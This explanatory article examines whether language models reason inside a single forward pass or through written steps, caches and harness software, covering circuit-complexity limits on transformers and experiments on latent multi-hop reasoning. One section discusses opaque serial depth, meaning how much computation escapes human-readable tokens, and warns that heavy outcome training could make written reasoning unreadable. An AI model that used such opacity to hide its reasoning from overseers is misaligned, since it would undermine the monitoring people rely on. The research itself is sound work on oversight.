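# Whether language models reason by themselves or through the state and software around them

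## The parts of the system and what it means to depend on one

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Chat assistants and coding agents combine such a model with other software. The model works on a text that grows as the job proceeds, and the software selects what goes into that text, runs searches and code, and stores notes for later. When such a system solves a hard problem, the result may have depended heavily on the written steps, the stored notes, or a program that called the model forty times and kept the best attempt. The usual description, that the model reasoned its way to the answer, may therefore be only partly right.

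Strictly speaking, the model is the weights (billions of numbers set by training) and the function they compute. Everything else can change while the model stays the same, so experiments can provide evidence about what did the reasoning.

### One question through a transformer

Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. When a transformer is used to answer the question "Which river flows through the capital of Austria?", software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, has 64 layers, and Llama-3.1-405B has 126.

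Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it receives, so every position has a running sum that passes from layer to layer. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

Attention is the only place where one token's vector can affect another's. As Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, set it out, the layer computes three new vectors at each position i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query with the keys at positions 1 to i, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

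aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ · kₜ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the vectors, and both sums run from 1 to i. In the example, the query at the last position might match the keys at "capital" and "Austria" strongly and the key at "the" hardly at all. The sums stop at i because, when the network generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This rule goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. It means that later text cannot change what the network computed at earlier positions.

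At the top of the stack the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. That completes one forward pass. Its product is a list of probabilities, and a separate piece of software picks a token from the list, either the most probable one or a weighted random draw. Suppose it picks "The". The software appends "The" to the question and runs the network again, and so on until the network yields a token that marks the end or the text hits a length limit. The probability of the whole text is the product of the single steps:

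P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Larger models run the same loop. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Its context window, the text it can read when it predicts the next token, holds a million tokens. This model also runs through a fixed number of layers for each prediction, which limits the computation one forward pass can do.

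To answer the question about Austria, the model has to identify Vienna before it can name the Danube. It might do this within one forward pass, with the lower layers producing a pattern that stands for Vienna and the upper layers using it. Or it might first write "The capital of Austria is Vienna", so that later passes can read the name from the text. This second method is written reasoning, also called chain of thought. Someone who sees only the word "Danube" cannot tell which method produced it.

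### What carries over from one run to the next

The weights stay the same from one forward pass to the next, while the key-value cache changes. When Kwon and colleagues examined a 13-billion-parameter model serving users on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, the weights took up about 65% of the memory and the cache took up close to 30%.

The cache saves time. Later tokens cannot change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token. The first pass processes the whole question in parallel and fills the cache, and each later pass processes one new token and adds its keys and values. The cache uses a lot of memory. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, give its size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number, which for Qwen3-32B is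 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 256 kibibytes. A text of 10,000 tokens takes up about 2.4 gibibytes.

In principle, the cache holds no information beyond the text and the model's fixed weights, because every key and value is computed from them. If it did, the system would have a hidden memory, and someone reading the transcript would miss part of the state. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six small models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache, then generated 30 tokens again from the same start, this time reprocessing the entire text at every step. All six models produced the same tokens both ways, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. Commercial servers also rely on this when memory runs short. Shi and colleagues explain that a server may discard a request's cache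 halfway through an answer and rebuild it later from the saved tokens.

Computers round numbers, so in 16-bit arithmetic (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the cached and uncached routes add numbers in different orders. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that the two routes eventually chose different tokens in every case. With 32-bit numbers, they chose the same tokens. The test by Qasim and colleagues, which seems to conflict with this result, used different models, different hardware and a different 16-bit format, and ran for only 30 tokens rather than 128. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model chooses, and so change the text that follows. It is hard to see how rounding could serve as a memory of the problem, but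 the cached route scored higher in eight of nine conditions, so the effect on scores was apparently not neutral.

The cache can carry useful information even though anyone can rebuild it from the text. If the layers worked out "Vienna" while processing the word "Austria", later positions can use that result through the cached keys and values, even if "Vienna" never appears in the text. A good deal of unwritten intermediate work may therefore pass from token to token. All of it comes from the weights and the text, so the same weights reading the same text will produce it again. The random draw that selects a token affects later computation only through the token itself, which becomes part of the text.

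Any other information that persists has to be stored outside the model, in a file or a database, and it normally returns as text. According to *InferScale* (2026), production memory systems add what they retrieve to the prompt, and the model processes it like any other input. The paper proposes a system that instead inserts precomputed keys and values directly into the cache. The visible text then no longer accounts for everything in the cache, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens that preceded it when they were computed.

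### What a recurrent network and a harness add

A recurrent network stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size set of numbers, which it updates at each token. Such networks predate the transformer. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained one on a prediction task using sentences with many nested clauses, and asked how a system with fixed resources could handle the open-endedness of language. The question still applies, because a recurrent state has to fit a text of any length into the same space and may lose some details, whereas a transformer's cache keeps an entry for every token.

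The recurrent design saves memory and computation, and some current models combine it with the ordinary one. Solar Open 2, a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, has three layers of linear attention, a relative of the recurrent design, for each ordinary attention layer. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), a million-token window takes about a quarter of the memory and computation it would need with only ordinary layers. A recurrent state, like a cache, is determined by the weights and the text, so a server that has kept the text can rebuild it. If the text has not been kept, the state is the only record of it.

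A harness is ordinary software wrapped around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it by what it decides: what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, when checks run and when to stop. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, shows how mundane the loop is:

1. Assemble the text of the task so far.
2. Run the model on it.
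3. If the output asks for a tool, such as a web search or a command on the computer, run the tool. If it is a final answer, deliver it.
4. Add the tool's result to the record.
5. If the record has grown too long, replace it with something shorter (compaction), and start again.

The model itself retains nothing between rounds, so in each round it has no access to anything the harness leaves out of the text in step 1.

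Writers on the subject disagree about whether any of this amounts to reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all the reasoning to the model and limits the harness to execution, memory, communication and monitoring. But *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists among the usual parts a verifier, which checks whether the task was done rather than relying on the model's report, and retry logic that can switch to another model. A component that rejects wrong answers has some influence on which answer the system gives. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, likewise holds that changing the harness can improve performance without changing the model.

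### What counts as reasoning

Whether the model or the system around it did the reasoning depends heavily on how reasoning is defined, and some definitions settle the question without an experiment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines reasoning as producing intermediate steps and an answer. Under that definition, a model that answers without writing any steps is not reasoning, whatever its layers do. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, a search through intermediate concepts in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what has been found so far. A fixed sequence of operations, however long, does not meet this definition. Answering the question about the Danube probably doesn't either, because it takes two lookups in a fixed order.

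A looser working definition of reasoning is reaching an answer by combining intermediate results when the answer itself is not already stored. This definition has the drawback of including some quite small feats, but it leaves experiments to decide whether the combining happens in the model's layers, in the text it writes or in a program.

Reasoning differs from recall. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of an exam question that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing from a lack of evidence. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot work it out by thinking. Often, though, the same question can require reasoning from one model and recall from another. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that after three school mathematics problems of a certain type, the fourth may still require reasoning, while after 10,000, the next may require only a familiar pattern. A model might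 also answer the Danube question by recall, since many texts mention Austria's capital and its river together.

Researchers therefore vary the question and check whether the model still answers correctly. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites two such results. Dziri and colleagues found that models can score well on tasks with several parts by matching patterns, which fails when someone systematically alters the problem. Berglund and colleagues found that models that have learned "A is B" often cannot supply "B is A". One would expect this second result if the model had stored a phrase that it could look up only from the beginning.

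An improvement from written steps does not by itself show that a task needed reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that written steps also helped models retrieve plain facts, and that most of the gain came from better recall, with little from splitting questions into parts. Part of the effect came from the extra tokens themselves, which let the network do more computation, and part came from related facts the model wrote down, which made the right one easier to recall.

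An explanation written after an answer cannot have contributed to it, because no position in the text can draw on later ones. An explanation written first could have contributed, but the model might have given the same answer without it. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to check written steps for faithfulness (whether they reflect how the model reached the answer) as well as for validity.

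### Three ways to depend on a part

Long multiplication shows why "depends on" needs some care. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986), in *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, observed that hardly anyone can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance. But people can see the first step, which is that 2 times 3 is 6, so they write a 6 under the 3 and the 2. Then they look at the changed page and see the next step. A pupil who continues this way writes down 686, 6,860 and 274,400, then adds them to get 281,946.

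The paper is **needed**. Take it away and most pupils will fail.

Whether the paper **makes the difference** depends on which pupils one compares, even though the paper does the same job in each comparison. If both pupils have paper and only one knows the times tables, the gap between their marks is due to the pupils. The whole gap is due to the paper if the pupils are equally good and only one has it.

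And the paper **computes** nothing. Every digit on it came out of the pupil's head, and the page merely held it until the pupil needed it again. With a pocket calculator, the product would come from the device and the pupil would only type. The mark at the end could well be the same, so the mark alone cannot show where the work happened. (Whether reliable paper counts as part of the pupil's mind is an old dispute in philosophy, and a separate one.)

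The corresponding experiments for a language model are to remove a part, to swap it while holding the rest fixed, and to trace where an intermediate result first appears. All three can mislead. If a model trained to write out its steps does badly without them, this may be partly because the situation is unfamiliar. Removing a part may also do no harm because something else takes its place. Rumelhart and colleagues thought that people multiply in their heads by imagining the paper. A pupil who can do that will get a small sum right without paper, even though the skill came from working on paper. A swap compares only two versions, and the result may not apply to a third. Tracing a pattern for Vienna to the middle layers is weak evidence that the model uses it until someone changes the pattern and the answer changes too.

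In the written answer about Austria, the text serves as the paper, because a forward pass produced "Vienna" and the text stored it. If the model instead writes a line of code and the harness runs it to get 281,946, the multiplication takes place outside the model. A harness that collects ten attempts, tests each and discards nine is harder to classify, because the model produced every attempt but the harness selected which one to keep.

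## What one forward pass can compute in theory

Qwen3-32B sends every text through the same 64 layers, whether the question is easy or hard. Each layer processes all positions in parallel. A longer text has more positions, so it gets more total computation, but not more steps in a row. A step that needs the result of another has to come later in the stack, so the fixed number of layers limits how many such steps one forward pass can perform.

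This arrangement suits some jobs well. To find out how often "the" occurs on a page, each position can check its own word, and attention can then average the results. Other jobs, like following a ball through a shell game, seem to need one step after another. Complexity theorists use a simple model called a circuit to check whether they actually do.

### Circuits and the class TC⁰

A circuit is a diagram of gates and wires with no loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a 0 or a 1 from the wires that feed it, and the answer comes out at the other end. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The depth is also the time the circuit takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready.

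The circuits that matter here have threshold gates as well as AND, OR and NOT gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs, counts the 1s, and compares the count with a fixed number. Given the inputs 110011, a gate that tests for "at most three" returns 0, because four of the inputs are 1s.

A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits for each problem, one for each input length n, and require that one simple program can generate them all. Without this rule, someone could build the answers to problems that no program can solve into the wiring. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve with threshold gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n and the depth stays constant. Without the threshold gates, the class is AC⁰, which is provably smaller. AC⁰ circuits cannot decide whether most of their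 input bits are 1 (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

TC⁰ includes problems that one might not expect a circuit of fixed depth to solve. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) cites proofs that multiplying a whole list of long numbers together is one of them. A pupil works out 343 × 822 one digit at a time, but multiplication doesn't have to be done that way.

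### Why a transformer stays inside TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. In their model, the vector at each position may take up c · log n bits, where n is the length of the text and c is a constant. A vector of that size can point to any position in the text but can't hold the whole text.

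The proof turns the transformer into a circuit piece by piece. A string of c · log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values. For any function of such a string, then, a circuit can simply contain a table of all the answers, with an AND gate for each possible value and OR gates that read out the result. The table has depth 3, and its size is a power of n, which TC⁰ allows. One layer of the transformer becomes the following circuit, which runs at all positions in parallel:

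1. Score the other positions against the current one, by table (depth 3).
2. Add up the scores (depth d⊕).
3. Divide each score by the sum and multiply it by the vector at that position, by table (depth 3).
4. Add up the results (depth d⊕).
5. Apply the feed-forward network, by table (depth 3).

Here d⊕ is the depth of a threshold circuit that adds n numbers approximately, and it does not depend on n. Each layer therefore costs 9 + 2d⊕. One more table looks up the vectors for the tokens at the start, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

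3 + (9 + 2d⊕) · d

This formula does not include the length of the text. Such a circuit would be impractical to build because its tables would be enormous, but the theorem only requires that it exist.

Companies can train transformers at a huge scale because the work divides among many processors. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this same property causes the limit, and that any design whose work divides as well may be similarly shallow. They call this the "parallelism tradeoff."

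### Five balls under five cups

Five cups stand in a row, with ball A under cup 1, ball B under cup 2 and so on up to E. Someone calls out a list of swaps, and the question is where each ball ends up. Suppose the swaps are cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2. Following along gives:

A B C D E → C B A D E → C B E D A → C D E B A → D C E B A

That took four steps, each starting from the row the previous one left. But two people could share the work. One works out the joint effect of the first two swaps without looking at any balls, and finds that whatever is under cup 1 moves to cup 5, 3 moves to 1, and 5 moves to 3. At the same time, the other does the same for the last two swaps and finds that 1 moves to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 to 1. In the second round they combine the two results. Ball A moves from 1 to 5 and stays there, B moves from 2 to 4, C from 3 to 1 and then to 2, D from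 4 to 1, and E from 5 to 3. They get the same row, D C E B A, in two rounds.

Combining n swaps takes about log₂ n rounds, so eight swaps need three rounds, a thousand need ten and a million need twenty. The method works because rearrangements are associative, meaning that (ab)(cd) has the same effect as ((ab)c)d. Each combination is a single table lookup, since five balls have only 120 arrangements and a table with 120 × 120 entries covers every case.

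Transformers can learn this method from examples. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the arrangement after every step of such a list. They copied activations from a run on one list into a run on another, and measured how much of the list they had to overwrite at each layer to change the answer. If a model uses pairing, the part they had to overwrite should grow exponentially with depth. Some models used plain pairing. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the arrangements, and then used pairing to choose among the rest. These models seemed less reliable on long lists. The researchers found no sign that any model followed the swaps one at a time.

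The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but TC⁰ requires a fixed depth. Most theorists think that fixed-depth threshold circuits can't solve the cups problem for lists of every length, because of a theorem that Barrington proved in 1986. The theorem is about NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth proportional to log n when each gate takes only two inputs. NC¹ includes evaluating any logical formula. Barrington showed that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a cups problem. If fixed-depth threshold circuits could solve the cups problem, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹. TC⁰ and NC¹ would then be the same class, but the usual conjecture is that they differ.

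The number of cups matters. For a single light switch, the order of the flips is irrelevant, so counting them is enough. With three or four cups the order does matter, but the rearrangements can still be broken down into a few stages in which it does not. Mathematicians call such a system solvable, and *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) cites a proof that every solvable case lies in TC⁰. Rearrangements of five or more objects are not solvable, as *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) points out, so they cannot be broken down this way.

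This problem matters mostly because it isn't limited to cups. Merrill and colleagues show that it also arises in a program that swaps the values of its variables, a story about people who trade coins, and a chess game whose record gives only the squares each piece left and reached. The task may be easier in standard chess notation, which also names the piece.

### What the limit assumes, and how far real models can get

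The cups result depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Nobody has proved that even one problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to test the conjecture. If a transformer learned a problem thought to lie outside TC⁰ from small cases and then solved much larger ones perfectly, this would be a hint that the conjecture is false.

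What a transformer can compute also depends on its numerical precision. Older proofs that it can compute anything a computer can assume unlimited precision, which is unrealistic. If the number of bits stays constant as the text grows, the transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number, so assuming log n bits, if anything, overstates their precision on very long texts.

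The theorem also covers only one forward pass. A model that writes down intermediate steps and reads them back can exceed the limit if it writes enough of them.

The assumption that probably matters most in practice is that the text grows without end while the number of layers stays the same. The theorem therefore has nothing to say about a list of ten swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how many layers a list of a given length needs. For the cups, and for any other task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, this many layers are enough:

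4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers could handle 64 swaps. (The paper's introduction gives 107, which ignores the rounding.) The 64 layers of Qwen3-32B would be enough for 16,384 swaps, and the 126 layers of Llama-3.1-405B would be enough for about a billion.

These figures mean that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences from a close relative of the cups problem, in which each item is a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps. For each depth they took the best of several runs and recorded how far into the sequence it stayed at least 95% accurate. The results fitted this line well:

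layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

On this line, 6 layers reach about 23 items and 24 layers reach about 310. Wider vectors helped far less. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network added only about seven items, so if that trend continued, such a network would need vectors of roughly 2⁴⁹ numbers to reach 310.

The networks in this experiment learned only this task. A general language model uses the same layers for grammar, facts and everything else, and training on ordinary text does little to teach it to combine swaps in pairs. It can probably follow a much shorter sequence of swaps than the formula allows.

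### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Adding blank tokens to the text lets a forward pass do more work in parallel, because it gives the model more positions to compute at. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomial padding (up to nᵏ blanks for an input of length n and some fixed k) solves exactly the problems in TC⁰. Earlier work had already shown that it could solve no problems outside TC⁰, so the new result is that it can solve every problem in TC⁰.

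The proof uses the fact that every problem in TC⁰ can be written as a logical formula about positions in the text, with phrases such as "there is a position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". If the formula has k variables and the text has n tokens, there are nᵏ ways to fill in the variables, and each gets its own blank token. The layers then evaluate the formula from the inside out, one level per layer, using attention to count. For a text of 100 tokens and a formula with three variables, this takes a million blanks, far more than anyone adds in experiments with filler tokens. The transformer stays inside TC⁰ with any polynomial number of blanks, because blanks don't add layers.

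A looped transformer runs a block of its layers several times before it outputs a token, so its depth can grow with the length of the text, n, while its weights stay the same. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, for any positive whole number d, transformers with polynomial padding and on the order of (log n)ᵈ loops can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. This class is defined like TC⁰, except that the circuit depth may grow in proportion to (log n)ᵈ.

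The cups problem needs only d = 1. Deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of n points also needs only d = 1, and this problem resembles drawing a conclusion through a long chain of facts. The construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* starts by marking every pair of points that has a direct link. The first loop marks i and j as connected if some point k has a link from i and a link to j, which finds all paths of up to two links. Each later loop doubles the maximum length by combining the paths already found, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops find every connected pair. Each triple (i, k, j) needs its own blank token, so the method uses n³ blanks and 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers in all.

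Even with a very large d, a transformer looped in this way can solve only problems that parallel computers can solve quickly, a class called NC. Most theorists believe that some problems with fast step-by-step solutions are not in NC. If they are right, the looped transformer could not, for example, evaluate an arbitrary circuit.

The padding and looping theorems describe an idealised transformer, in which each attention head attends only to the best-matching positions and weights them equally. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) showed that transformers with ordinary attention can solve the same classes of problems, at least if a simple program may adjust the model to the length of the text. Once the model has log n bits of precision, neither wider vectors nor more precision enlarges these classes. With constant precision, the classes shrink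 to ACᵈ, the versions without threshold gates. Only experiments can show whether training produces models that use loops well.

### Opaque serial depth

TC⁰ sorts problems into classes but does not give a number for a particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes one, the length of the longest chain of operations that a system can carry out between two points where a person can read the intermediate result. In an ordinary chat model, the readable points are the tokens, so the chain runs through one forward pass.

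Their circuits carry ordinary numbers rather than bits. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number, and each gate counts as one step. The depth of a network f with S weights is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of size polynomial in S of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

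The limit on size rules out a circuit that lists the answer to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably hopeless in general, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of a circuit that follows the network's own computation. This gives an upper bound on the depth of the shallowest one.

The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

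- In the first hidden layer there is only one input, so each unit needs one multiplication and the replacement step: 2.
- In the second, each unit needs one round of multiplications, two rounds to add four numbers in pairs, and the replacement step: 4.
- The output needs one round of multiplications and two rounds of addition: 3.

The total is 9. Addition in pairs works just like the swaps, so a sum of n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. (A threshold circuit adds n numbers at a fixed depth because its gates can take any number of inputs, so these depths are not comparable with those in the TC⁰ proof.)

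The same counting works for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest of the four that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed has a billion weights and 26 layers. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers adds 169 steps. In the other four, attention covers the whole text of T tokens, and each adds 151 + 2 log₂ T. Looking up the input vectors and producing the output takes another 48. The total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 for the longest text the model accepts. The largest model, with 27 billion weights, has an upper bound of 11,662, which is only 2.6 times the depth of the smallest. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps in the largest model.

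Other designs allow much more unreadable computation. In the formulas below, which omit constant factors, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the vectors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | Longest unreadable path |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L (log T + log D) | The layers of one forward pass |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | The layers, plus the state along the whole text |
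| Continuous latent thought, K steps | L K (log T + log D) | All K passes, one after another |
| Memory that keeps vectors between queries | No bound in terms of L, T and D | Everything that went into the memory |
| Text diffusion | Depth of one run of the network | One round of revision |

In continuous latent thought, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input after each pass, instead of choosing a token. The formula assumes that nobody can read these vectors. A text diffusion model drafts the whole text at once and revises it over several rounds. Its depth stays low only if each draft counts as readable.

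With the dimensions of the Gemma model with a billion weights and a text of 32,768 tokens, the transformer formula gives 676, the recurrent formula gives about 361,000, and a thousand steps of latent thought give 676,000. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constants, but the constants are very unlikely to account for differences this large.

Much of the upper bound of 4,490 steps is routine arithmetic, so it does not mean that the model can reason through that many steps. For example, rescaling a vector of 1,152 numbers takes 17 steps, and the small Gemma model does this at least four times in every layer. The bound also does not show that the model has learned to use the depth it has.

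A shallower circuit for the same function may also exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 5,728 for the small Gemma model, higher than their hand calculation because it missed some shortcuts they had found. The gap between apparent and necessary depth may be much larger in recurrent networks. Merrill and colleagues proved that several recurrent designs with simple update rules stay inside TC⁰, which means constant-depth circuits can compute the same functions however long the chain of updates is.

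Bounds for different models should be compared carefully for the same reason. The calculator gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses a similar number of weights per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the mixture design likely lowers the depth. But the mixture model also had 28 layers rather than 48, and they measured it on 512 tokens rather than 128,000, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the experts.

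The bound is more informative about what a single pass cannot do, because it rules out solving any problem that needs a longer chain of steps. The model would have to put some of that work into tokens, where someone could read it. Reading them only helps if they mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that much heavier training on task success could make written reasoning harder to understand. If it became completely unreadable, the chain of computation that no one can read would run through every written token, and an ordinary transformer would have an opaque depth like that of continuous latent thought.

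## What models solve when they must answer at once

A transformer's depth limits what one forward pass can do, but only experiments can show how much a trained model does with the layers it has. In the basic experiment, the prompt tells the model to give only its answer, and the researchers check that it wrote no working first. A correct answer must then come from computation in the layers, recall or a lucky guess, and most of the difficulty is in telling which.

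### Shortcuts to a two-hop answer

The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" takes two hops, or fact retrievals: the actress was born in 1984, and the 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles. But a model could answer "the United States" without retrieving the year, because Johansson is American and many web pages mention her together with the country. It could also ignore her and name the country that appears most often in sentences of this kind.

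Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to block both routes. They generated about 100,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They removed every question whose two ends (here, the actress and the country) appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the training text that AI companies rarely publish. This left 7,232 questions. They also examined an older set of questions and found that 85% were open to shortcuts.

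Yang and colleagues tested 41 models and scored each one only on questions where it knew both facts separately. The best models got about 80% right when the middle fact was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a certain university is, but only about 5% when it was a year. Letting the models write out steps raised the scores a lot and made them much more even across the kinds of middle fact. The 80% comes from a small sample, since only 166 of the questions use a country and almost 7,000 use a year, but the gap is still very large. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that relations like birth years are harder to combine, but it covers only single-layer transformers.

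### Invented facts

Even after filtering, some page outside the collection might mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. In their fictional world, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They generated 693 such trios and trained language models on them, with each fact in its own document and worded 30 ways.

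For 450 of the trios, the training text also included the two-hop question with its answer, so the models could learn what kind of task this was. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts. The test asked about these 243, with questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" No text connected Russ with Showing, so a model that answered correctly at once would have to combine the two facts.

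Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts, and they did well when they could write down the spouse's name first. Without that step, all four did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability the model assigned to the right city, which was about the same as for a city taken at random from the other answers.

One possible cause is the order of the layers. If the network stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it retrieves the name "Hay" too late for the second lookup. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so a model with only this problem would score near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training one set of facts only into the lower layers and the other only into higher ones. The models still failed,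 as they did when the training rewarded them for forming the spouse's name in a middle layer.

Two changes did help. One was to put both facts in the same training document, or in the prompt along with facts about ten other couples. The training version is weaker evidence than it looks, because a document containing both Russ and Showing lets the model connect them directly. The prompt version avoids this problem, but the model only has to read the facts, not remember them.

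The other change was to invent only one of the two facts. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on the model already knowing when Scala came out. Then they asked when her favourite language came out. Over 17 sets of facts like this, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that needed both. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have scored close to 65%, so it apparently combined them about a third of the time.

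That score is modest, but it's hard to attribute to a shortcut, since none leads from a fictional person to the release year of a real language. It is still unclear why one real fact makes so much difference. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a name the network has learned to produce as an answer may be in the wrong form to start the next lookup. That would explain the failures with two invented facts, but not why the problem goes away when the second fact is real.

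### Longer chains

In September 2026, Subramani published a blog post comparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, many of them newly written. Each prompt included an instruction to give the final answer as the first token. Subramani ran every prompt at least 20 times on each model, for a total of 540 runs per model, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

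One question asks for a chemical element and starts from Albert Einstein. It goes like this:

1. Einstein was born in Ulm.
2. The longest river through Ulm is the Danube.
3. The last national capital on the Danube before the sea is Belgrade.
4. Belgrade's airport has the name of an inventor.
5. The inventor's surname has a certain number of letters.
6. One element has that number as its atomic number.

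(Subramani omitted the answers from the version on the forum LessWrong to keep them out of training data.) The same question can also start further along the chain, which shows how each extra step affects the score.

| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
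| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Adding Einstein's birthplace, a very well-known fact, to the chain cut Astra's score from 62% to 20%. This suggests that the longer chain, rather than missing knowledge, caused the drop. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three.

The lowest scores in the table mean little by themselves. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that understood only the end of the question could guess among about seven elements and might be right a fifth of the time. Repeated runs of one prompt also measure performance on that prompt, not on long chains in general. But guessing can hardly explain Astra's scores on the versions with three to five steps, which drop as steps are added, as one would expect.

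Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once per token, and Subramani suspects that this explains the improvement. The machine-learning writer Raschka, however, treats accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours.

### Turning accuracy into minutes

Counting hops works for trivia but not for algebra or chess, so researchers compare tasks on a common scale by how long a person would need to do them. The idea comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

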